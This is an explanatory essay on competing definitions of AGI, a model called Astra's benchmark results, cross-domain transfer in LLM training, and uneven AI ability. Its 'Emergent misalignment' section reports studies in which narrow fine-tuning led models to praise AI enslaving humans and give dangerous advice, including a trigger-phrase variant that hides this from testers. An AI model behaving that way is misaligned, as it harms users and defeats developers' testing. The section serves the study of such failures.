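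Chollet doesn't present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all we mean by the word. A retired judge who is slow to learn new software may still be very good at weighing evidence, and Chollet's formula doesn't count that skill unless the judge also learned it efficiently.

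### Comparisons with people and with paid work

Many people use AGI to mean a system that performs at human level on most cognitive tasks. This is easier to understand than either formula, but it leaves much undefined. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework rates breadth and depth of performance separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the framework placed the leading language models of its time at the lowest AGI level, "Emerging AGI". The paper also discusses a proposal with thirty-three authors that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Surveys of AI researchers use a far stricter standard, under which machines must outperform people at every task.

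OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson responded in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked what tools and memory the system may use.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more specifically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must therefore act largely on its own and beat people rather than match them. Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If a government doubled the pay of carers, care would make up a larger share of economically valuable work, and a software agent would be further from AGI even though it hadn't changed. The definition is still useful for predicting effects on employment, but it is an odd way to define a kind of intelligence.

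### Which definitions Astra meets

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, tried to compare Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its report of 10 September 2026, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, responded to Greg Brockman and to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who had announced that "AGI has arrived". The report notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

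Astra's results vary widely across kinds of task. It nearly reached the maximum score in research mathematics and scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Even with tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results can't be read directly as above or below human level, because the comparison gives no human score for most of them.

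| Definition or test | Where Astra stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Untestable, since nobody can calculate it |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Met for one set of games in one setup, otherwise untested |
| Human level on most cognitive tasks | Met in mathematics; the overall answer depends on the list of tasks |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Untested |
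| Passes for a person in conversation | Passed by an earlier OpenAI model, not tested on Astra |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not tried |
| Expert level at every task | Failed |

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its games, Astra usually needed fewer moves than people, but moves are only one measure of efficiency. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, and Astra cost far more. The move count also leaves out whatever relevant knowledge Astra gained in training, which Chollet's formula would include. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

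OpenAI's economic definition of AGI remains untested. The company's most relevant evaluation is GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the launch announcement for Astra had no GDPval score, so Brockman declared the AGI era without publishing that result.

Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have agreed on ten varied tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. After Astra's release, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of them as far as he knew, and that he would like to see Astra try. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his remarks, along with a reader's complaint that his standard was quite high.

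The AGI Society also distinguishes Astra's abilities from those of OpenAI's other systems, which the public debate tends not to do. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities.

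### The argument that AGI is already here

Some researchers had reached Brockman's conclusion months earlier, and with an actual argument. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, answered yes. The four of them work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their argument has roughly these steps:

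1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. They have it to different degrees and with different strengths, so a machine with an uneven profile can have it too.
3. General intelligence means competence in many domains, with real depth in them. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mind, a body or independent goals.
4. We should judge machines on the kind of evidence we accept for people, which is what they can do.
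5. Current language models converse like people, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
6. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it as well.

Chen and colleagues assume the first step. They set aside the view that not even people have general intelligence as too far removed from most discussion of AI. For the second step, they point out that children, average adults and Einstein all count as generally intelligent.

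The third step excludes most of the usual objections. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, explains that the four cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence doesn't depend on movement. They answer the complaint that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories. They concede that models don't form goals of their own, but write that "intelligence does not require autonomy".

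For the fourth and fifth steps, they sort the evidence into levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and they cite a March 2025 study in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Next comes expert performance, and above it are revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require because very few people make any. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI has since reached the top level in mathematics.

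Chen and colleagues argue most convincingly against people who hold machines to standards they would never apply to another person. Their argument is weakest where it lists what general intelligence doesn't require. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition and theirs does not, so a system can qualify as general under one definition but not the other, even when everyone agrees about how it behaves.

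In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) disputes the fourth step. He argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do. For language models, he thinks we have a sufficient one, because engineers know that the models predict tokens by statistical optimisation. But engineers can know how a model was trained without knowing what it learned, and Leon Bergen, one of the four, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's standard also has the strange consequence that people would no longer qualify as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely.

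The blog post *Turing cycles*, by a philosopher, objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

### Benchmarks and flexibility

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the long version of a response in Nature. It argues that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence. It says AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. A benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions, and developers have strong financial reasons to train models on similar problems. A model can therefore score well on many benchmarks and still fail when circumstances change slightly.

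The same behaviour can have different causes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this didn't mean they could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see something similar in a comparison of how people and language models rate news sources. The two often agreed, but the models gave confident verdicts on thin evidence where people tended to withhold judgment.

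Some of their factual claims are out of date. They played down AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the models mainly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were merely obscure. Navier–Stokes, however, is a famous problem. They also wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the Navier–Stokes proof or with Astra's success on most of the OSWorld tasks, which took it about 40 minutes each.

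Their claim about unfamiliar situations is also somewhat weaker now. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in April 2026 that even the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and that a rapid rise would represent real progress towards AGI. That rise came within five months, but it shows flexibility in small games with fixed rules, not in a hospital or a law firm.

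Their economic evidence is harder to judge. They cite studies from 2023, before today's agents, which found that AI could reliably do few workplace tasks. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and most of those years are still to come.

A high score is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that the test resembles them, and the large effect of the setup on Astra's results is a good reason for caution. One possible remedy is to withhold the tasks until the test begins. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that does this and lets a judge design any task.

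The reply is less convincing about the history of the term "AGI". Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as a recent dilution, but Gubrud's 1997 definition already included the ability to take over human work.

### Whether the dispute is about facts or words

One way to find out is to drop the term "AGI" and see what the two sides still disagree about. Even if they agreed on every score Astra has achieved and on its lack of independent goals, they would still make different predictions about how well it would cope with, say, a month of unsupervised work in an unfamiliar office. That is a factual disagreement, which a trial could test. Whether a system that passed the trial but had no goals of its own should be called "general" is mostly a question of words.

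Forecasts of AGI depend partly on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are old now, but the 69-year gap shows how much a definition can matter. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with the same definition and the same information often disagree, so better definitions would settle only part of the dispute.

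Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. Those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without data on jobs. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results would probably change the score for learning efficiency. His main observation, that the definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one, doesn't depend on the scores.

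He explains why the dispute persists with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued in the 1950s that some concepts are "essentially contested". Democracy is a standard example. Calling a country democratic both describes and praises it, and democracy has several ingredients, such as fair elections and equal influence. Two well-informed people can agree on all the facts about a country and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because they rank the ingredients differently.

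"General intelligence" has the same features. It is a compliment as well as a description, it has many components, and people revise it as new cases appear. Gallie also required the rival parties to share an original example that they all accept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. Humans are the obvious candidate for that example, but Legg and Hutter weren't sure that humans would score especially well on their measure. The comparison explains why the dispute lasts, but whether Astra meets a given definition of AGI is still a question of fact.

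In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes a related argument mathematically. He holds that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is far away". To complete it, one must specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. His condition for breadth is that the system scores at least θ on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

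Generality is relative to the tasks a system faces. A system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if only the first comes up and fail if only the second does. A single task is not a test of breadth, but the choice of tasks also matters in realistic cases. An evaluator who draws tasks mainly from mathematics and one who draws them mainly from office automation could reach opposite conclusions about Astra.

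Majumdar overstates his result when he says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality. His theorem assumes a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose a system fails 2% of tasks and the limit is 5%. Even if it fails every added task, those tasks have to make up about 3% of the new mix before its failure rate exceeds the limit. Only a system already at the limit can lose generality through an arbitrarily small change.

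### A destination that was clear from far away

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains the confusion more sympathetically. He compares AGI to a destination that is clear from far away but vague up close. Someone driving from Scotland to London can follow the signs for hours without knowing exactly where London begins. It becomes hard to say whether they have arrived only when they reach the suburbs, and that doesn't mean London isn't a real place. Similarly, when the best AI systems played chess or recognised speech, researchers could use "AGI" to point in a direction without agreeing on a threshold.

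One definition, expert-level performance at every task that human experts can do, also stays clear as systems approach it. Majumdar's argument applies only if the system fails at least one task. If it fails none, how often each task comes up makes no difference, and evaluators with different priorities will all reach the same verdict. They still have to agree on which tasks to include, such as whether physical work counts, but not on which tasks matter most.

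Chen and colleagues would object that no person meets this standard, so it can't be what we mean by general intelligence in people. That is true, but a definition can be coherent and useful for planning without describing any individual. This definition's main drawback is that it provides very little information about systems that fall short, since it puts Astra and a pocket calculator in the same category because neither is AGI.

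## How competence carries over from one domain to another

Training a language model on one task can make it better or worse at another. Researchers call such an improvement transfer. A system that can use in one domain what it learned in another is harder to call narrow, even if its training was narrow.

### Shared representations and examples in the prompt

During pretraining, a single network learns to predict text of every kind, from recipes to court judgments, using the same set of adjustable values. Training tends to strengthen changes that capture something common to many documents, such as what "opposite" means or how a proof proceeds, because they improve predictions more often than changes that help with only one document. As a result, the model develops internal representations, patterns of activity that stand for concepts, which it uses across many subjects.

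Researchers can see some of this sharing directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal patterns for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages, while other patterns tracked which language to answer in. When they replaced the pattern for "small" with the one for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" instead.

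Learning theory gives a reason to expect training on related tasks together to help with new ones. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) extends a standard result that limits how much worse a system can do on new data than on its training data. By its calculation, learning n related tasks together shrinks that limit by a factor of about √n, so with 100 tasks it is about a tenth as large. The guarantee applies only to new tasks from the same pool as the old ones, so it doesn't establish whether learning mathematics should help with law.

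A model can also take up a new task without retraining, through in-context learning. Suppose a warehouse clerk writes that "lamp, 4" becomes "4L" and "chair, 2" becomes "2C", then adds "stool, 6". A current model will answer "6S". In the first example, the 4 could be the quantity or the number of letters in "lamp". The second example rules out the letter count, since "chair" has five letters.

The model does this through attention, which lets the calculation for each new token draw on all the earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) identified components that find an earlier place similar to the current one and make whatever came next there more likely. In the clerk's prompt, the earlier places are the points just after "becomes", each followed by a quantity and then an initial. None of the model's adjustable values change during this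 process, so if the clerk opens a new conversation without the examples, the model can no longer apply the code.

OpenAI's GPT-3 brought in-context learning to wide attention in 2020. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al.) reported that the model got 34% of three-digit additions right without examples and 80% with some in the prompt. Current models often need only a description of the task.

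### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Post-training changes the model's adjustable values, so its effects persist. Researchers have studied transfer at this stage by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. They usually train on mathematics because a program can check the answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 publicly available models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. They then trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and got a reward for correct answers.

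Reinforcement learning and imitation of long worked solutions both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but had very different effects on other tasks. The model's score on a programming test rose from 29.7% to 40.6% after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9% after imitation. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 69.2% to 70.0% after reinforcement learning and fell to 42.3% after imitation. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning altered the model's internal representations less, which may be why it did less damage.

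The favorable findings about reinforcement learning held up only partly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on mathematics problems from the same collection. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on several other tests moved in opposite directions.

| Test (scores in %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
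|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science questions (Science) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Some of the apparent transfer comes from how researchers run the tests. After training, Qwen's score on the planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% in Huan and colleagues' study, a gain of 55 points, and from 54.3% to 66.1% in Cheng and colleagues' study, a gain of 12 points. Because the final scores were so close, most of the larger gain probably reflects the test setup.

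A model may also score poorly because it gives correct answers in the wrong format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after it was trained to imitate examples of a different kind of mathematical task. The starting score was low largely because the model did not follow the answer template. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and this second gain is better evidence of transfer.

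Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Changes outside the training domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Models trained on mathematics improved at programming and vice versa, but training on either or both did not improve average scores on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

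In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. They say the weak transfer is consistent across base models, but a different base model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

Transfer is often easier in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with a program that only checks for correct answers did much less for performance on open-ended requests. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models became worse at logic puzzles after training on mathematics.

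Most of these experiments used models much smaller than Astra and trained them on a single subject, whereas leading developers train on many subjects at once. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how transfer works than of how much transfer occurs in leading models.

### How practice can help one task and hurt another

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple mathematical model. They divide solving a problem into choosing a method and carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the methods that worked in training more likely on other problems too, if the problems look similar to the network. In the idealised case, the trained model uses only the favoured methods and keeps them in their original proportions:

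chance of choosing a method that works = (original share of methods that are both favoured and work) / (original share of all favoured methods)

Suppose an untrained model tackles a certain puzzle with algebra 50% of the time, by listing cases 20% of the time and by trial and error 30% of the time. Suppose also that training on mathematics eliminates trial and error and leaves the other two methods in the same ratio. The chance of listing cases then rises from 20% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, which helps if only that method solves the puzzle. If only trial and error works, the model can no longer solve it. The same training can therefore help or hurt on a new task, depending on which method the task needs.

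Cheng and colleagues also examined real solutions. They collected 16 attempts from Qwen at each of 240 questions, before and after training, and had another model sort the attempts by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. However, 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Those methods may have been rare before training rather than new.

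Training on logic puzzles can improve a model's performance in mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a model with 7 billion parameters on only four kinds of logic puzzle, then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The starting model solved 16% of the problems at least once. It solved 23% after imitating worked puzzle solutions and 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles.

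The researchers also counted the steps of each kind in the model's mathematical work. Imitating puzzle solutions raised the number of checks per attempt from 0.1 to 4, and the model began to propose tentative ideas and to back out of dead ends. Reinforcement learning then made its chains of calculation and checking longer but cut the number of tentative ideas by 70%. When the researchers added a reward for correct solutions that were unusual, the model kept more of its exploratory habits and solved 36% of the problems. So the model mostly carried over a way of working from the puzzles. It already knew a good deal of mathematics from earlier training but had written very short solutions, so it had a lot to gain from learning to work at length.

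### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one domain can also make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for something harmless. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or values. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

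Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to change the model's conduct. The apparent intention behind the code mattered, since a malicious or careless assistant would write a reply that hides a flaw from a trusting user. In another version, the researchers paired the insecure code with a trigger phrase, and the broad misconduct appeared only when the phrase was in the prompt, so a developer who tested that model without the phrase would have missed it.

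Later experiments showed that the effect isn't limited to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal pattern linked to morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening the pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

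These experiments concern conduct more than competence, but they undermine a common way of classifying systems. A company that fine-tunes a language model only to write code might reasonably call the product narrow on the single-task reading, yet the fine-tuning can change how the model answers questions about medicine or marriage. Narrow training does not necessarily make a broad model's behaviour narrow. A chess engine lacks this breadth, so training it on bad moves would affect only how it plays chess.

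### Unfamiliar games and the software around the model

Studies of post-training measure what a model carries from one known subject to another. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, tests whether a model can use what it has learned in unfamiliar situations. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so wasted moves lower the score.

Success at one kind of puzzle is a poor guide to success at these games. The first ARC-AGI benchmark consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on those puzzles and 2.55% on the games. By 20 November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% on the games. The best score in April had been below 1%.

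The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with ARC Prize's "provider adapter". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the software matters so much, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasons before each move, often at length, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, including what the model had seen when it first explored.

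OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning between moves, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model's software summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The provider adapter also lets Astra keep its earlier work. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. Keeping its earlier work helped more than thinking harder about each move. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

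The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, in its reply to OpenAI, defended the standard harness by saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on, so the standard harness tests a configuration that few customers use. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a product can do.

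It is a mistake to compare models using scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A label like "general" therefore applies to a whole system, including its memory and tools, at least as much as to a model, and a claim that Astra is or isn't general is incomplete unless it specifies the software around the model. If the threshold for generality were 80% on these games, whether Astra met it would depend on that software. Most of the performance still comes from the model, because the adapter contains no information about any game and only preserves what Astra has worked out. Sol also had its reasoning preserved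 in OpenAI's test and did much worse, though on a different set of games.

### Transfer or coverage

The most serious objection to all this evidence is that apparent transfer may only be wide coverage. Developers train the leading models on such varied text and practice problems that almost any test closely resembles something in the training data. A model that seems to carry a skill from mathematics to planning may have learned planning separately, and later training may only have made that ability visible. This objection generalizes Goertzel's argument that language models have a closed but very large scope.

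Some of the transfer studies support the objection. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. The paper attributes this to the first three being common in pretraining text and the others being rarer, which left less for the training to bring out. Similarly, *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on any of four domains improved mathematics, but that improving at logic and puzzles mostly required training on those domains.

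In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success on a single attempt at problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solved 83%. Training had apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve and less likely to find unusual solutions to the rest. Lucky guesses inflate these figures, though, because every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics increased the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This doesn't prove that the model learned a new method, because training may have made a method it already used very rarely common enough to appear.

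Researchers have several ways to test whether a model is transferring a skill or was trained on the same kind of task. The simplest is to search the training text for the test questions. Brown and colleagues searched for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems used to test GPT-3 and found only 17, far too few to explain its 80% accuracy. This rules out memorised answers as the explanation, but not practice on very similar questions.

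A stronger method is to use tests the developers cannot have seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published, to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. Astra's results come from such a set. The rules of an unpublished game can't be in the training data, so Astra must have worked them out while playing. In a less formal test, Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after Sol's training data ends.

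A defender of the coverage view could reply that Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games, and a developer could build many more like them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how it works. He considers the key question to be how robustly it can model new situations. Practice on similar games would make Astra's achievement less surprising, but the model would still have had to apply general exploration skills to rules it had never met.

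The most direct test is to remove a subject from training and see whether the skill appears anyway. Maniparambil and colleagues left mathematics out of post-training, but the model's pretraining data had already included it. A complete test would also remove mathematics from pretraining, which is expensive and difficult because it appears in texts about almost everything.

The evidence so far suggests that pretraining supplies most of the facts and methods, and that the model can then apply them to problems that are not in its training data. For the leading models, it is unclear how different those problems can be from the training data, because the developers don't publish that data. Results from the small models show that success in one domain doesn't reliably predict success in another, so each important use needs its own test.

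### Learning that does not last

What a model learns in context is temporary. Working out a game doesn't change Astra's parameters, so it will have to work out the game again next time unless some software has saved its notes. A person who has learned a game usually keeps some of the skill without trying.

Developers work around this by giving models files to store notes in, or by summarising long histories, as OpenAI does with compaction. These methods can preserve facts and plans over long tasks, but summaries leave things out, and notes help only if the model finds and reads them.

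The alternative is to retrain the model on its experience, but training in one domain can interfere with skills in others. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate worked mathematics solutions, its programming score fell from 30.5% to 8.9% and its instruction-following score from 69.3% to 23.9%. It scored zero on two other tests, which suggests that it had stopped giving answers in the expected form rather than forgotten everything it knew. Reinforcement learning did much less damage, but it needs a reliable way to score each attempt, which is missing for much of what an employee learns in a new job.

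## Uneven ability and attempts to measure generality by degree

A language model's average score can hide a large gap between its results on the ARC-AGI puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 90% on the original puzzles, 61% on a harder set and 10% on the games, which averages to 54%. Researchers disagree about whether any single number could express how general such a system is, and several have tried to construct one.

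### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are philosophers, want to discard the usual line that runs from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Their argument rests on five claims:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
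3. To turn all this into one score, somebody has to list the kinds and give each a weight.
4. No list and no set of weights is the correct one, and equally plausible choices give very different scores.
5. So any single scale of general intelligence is partly arbitrary.

The definition in the first claim is close to Legg and Hutter's, and few people would dispute the second or third. The fourth is harder to establish. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, and argue that there will always be a similarly plausible Model Y that gives a very different rating. They also point out that the tasks humans choose are parochial. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea.

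The fourth claim would be false if general intelligence were a single real capacity that showed up in almost any reasonable set of tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it is. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several more specific aptitudes. They accept that IQ tests may track some broader set of abilities in people, but that correlation would hold within one species, and a language model that does well on the same puzzles need not have the other abilities.

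"Strange intelligence" is a proposed term for systems whose strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern, while "familiar intelligence" refers to those that resemble us. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog, for example, is more familiar than an octopus. A system can be outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, or inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Calling a system strange therefore doesn't indicate how capable it is.

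The idea builds on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant systems" for systems that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that nobody could distinguish from a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. Chatbots already know too much for that and would have to be "dumbed down" to qualify. Anyone who expects a humanlike stage before superhuman AI might therefore wait for one that never comes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree but have reservations about the word "savant", which comes from a label for disabled people with an extraordinary skill. People have often used that label to stereotype autistic people, many of whom don't have that combination of skill and deficit.

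If AI is strange in this sense, one ridiculous mistake or one brilliant result proves little about its general intelligence. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't notice. This finding counts against critics who have taken the mistakes as proof that the classifiers learned nothing real. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

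### The consultants and the bridge

The best-known evidence of unevenness comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023. On 18 realistic tasks, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On another task, which was to advise a company about its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

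Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". They chose the brand task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such tasks are in consulting. It also measured consultants working with the model, so a wrong answer did harm only when a consultant accepted it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the experiment showed that a tool can improve a professional's work on most tasks and make it worse on another that looks no harder.

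Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an economist's account of why such failures matter more to users than average scores suggest. He places all possible tasks on a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the rest from the nearest point on each side. If those points are at distances a and b from the task, the expected squared error is:

error = (a × b) / (a + b)

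The error halfway across a gap is 1 × 1 / 2, or 0.5, when the gap is 2 units, and 4 × 4 / 8, or 2, when it is 8 units.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. The 5-metre average would mislead a walker who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe. When the pylons are placed at random, the average span underfoot is twice the ordinary average.

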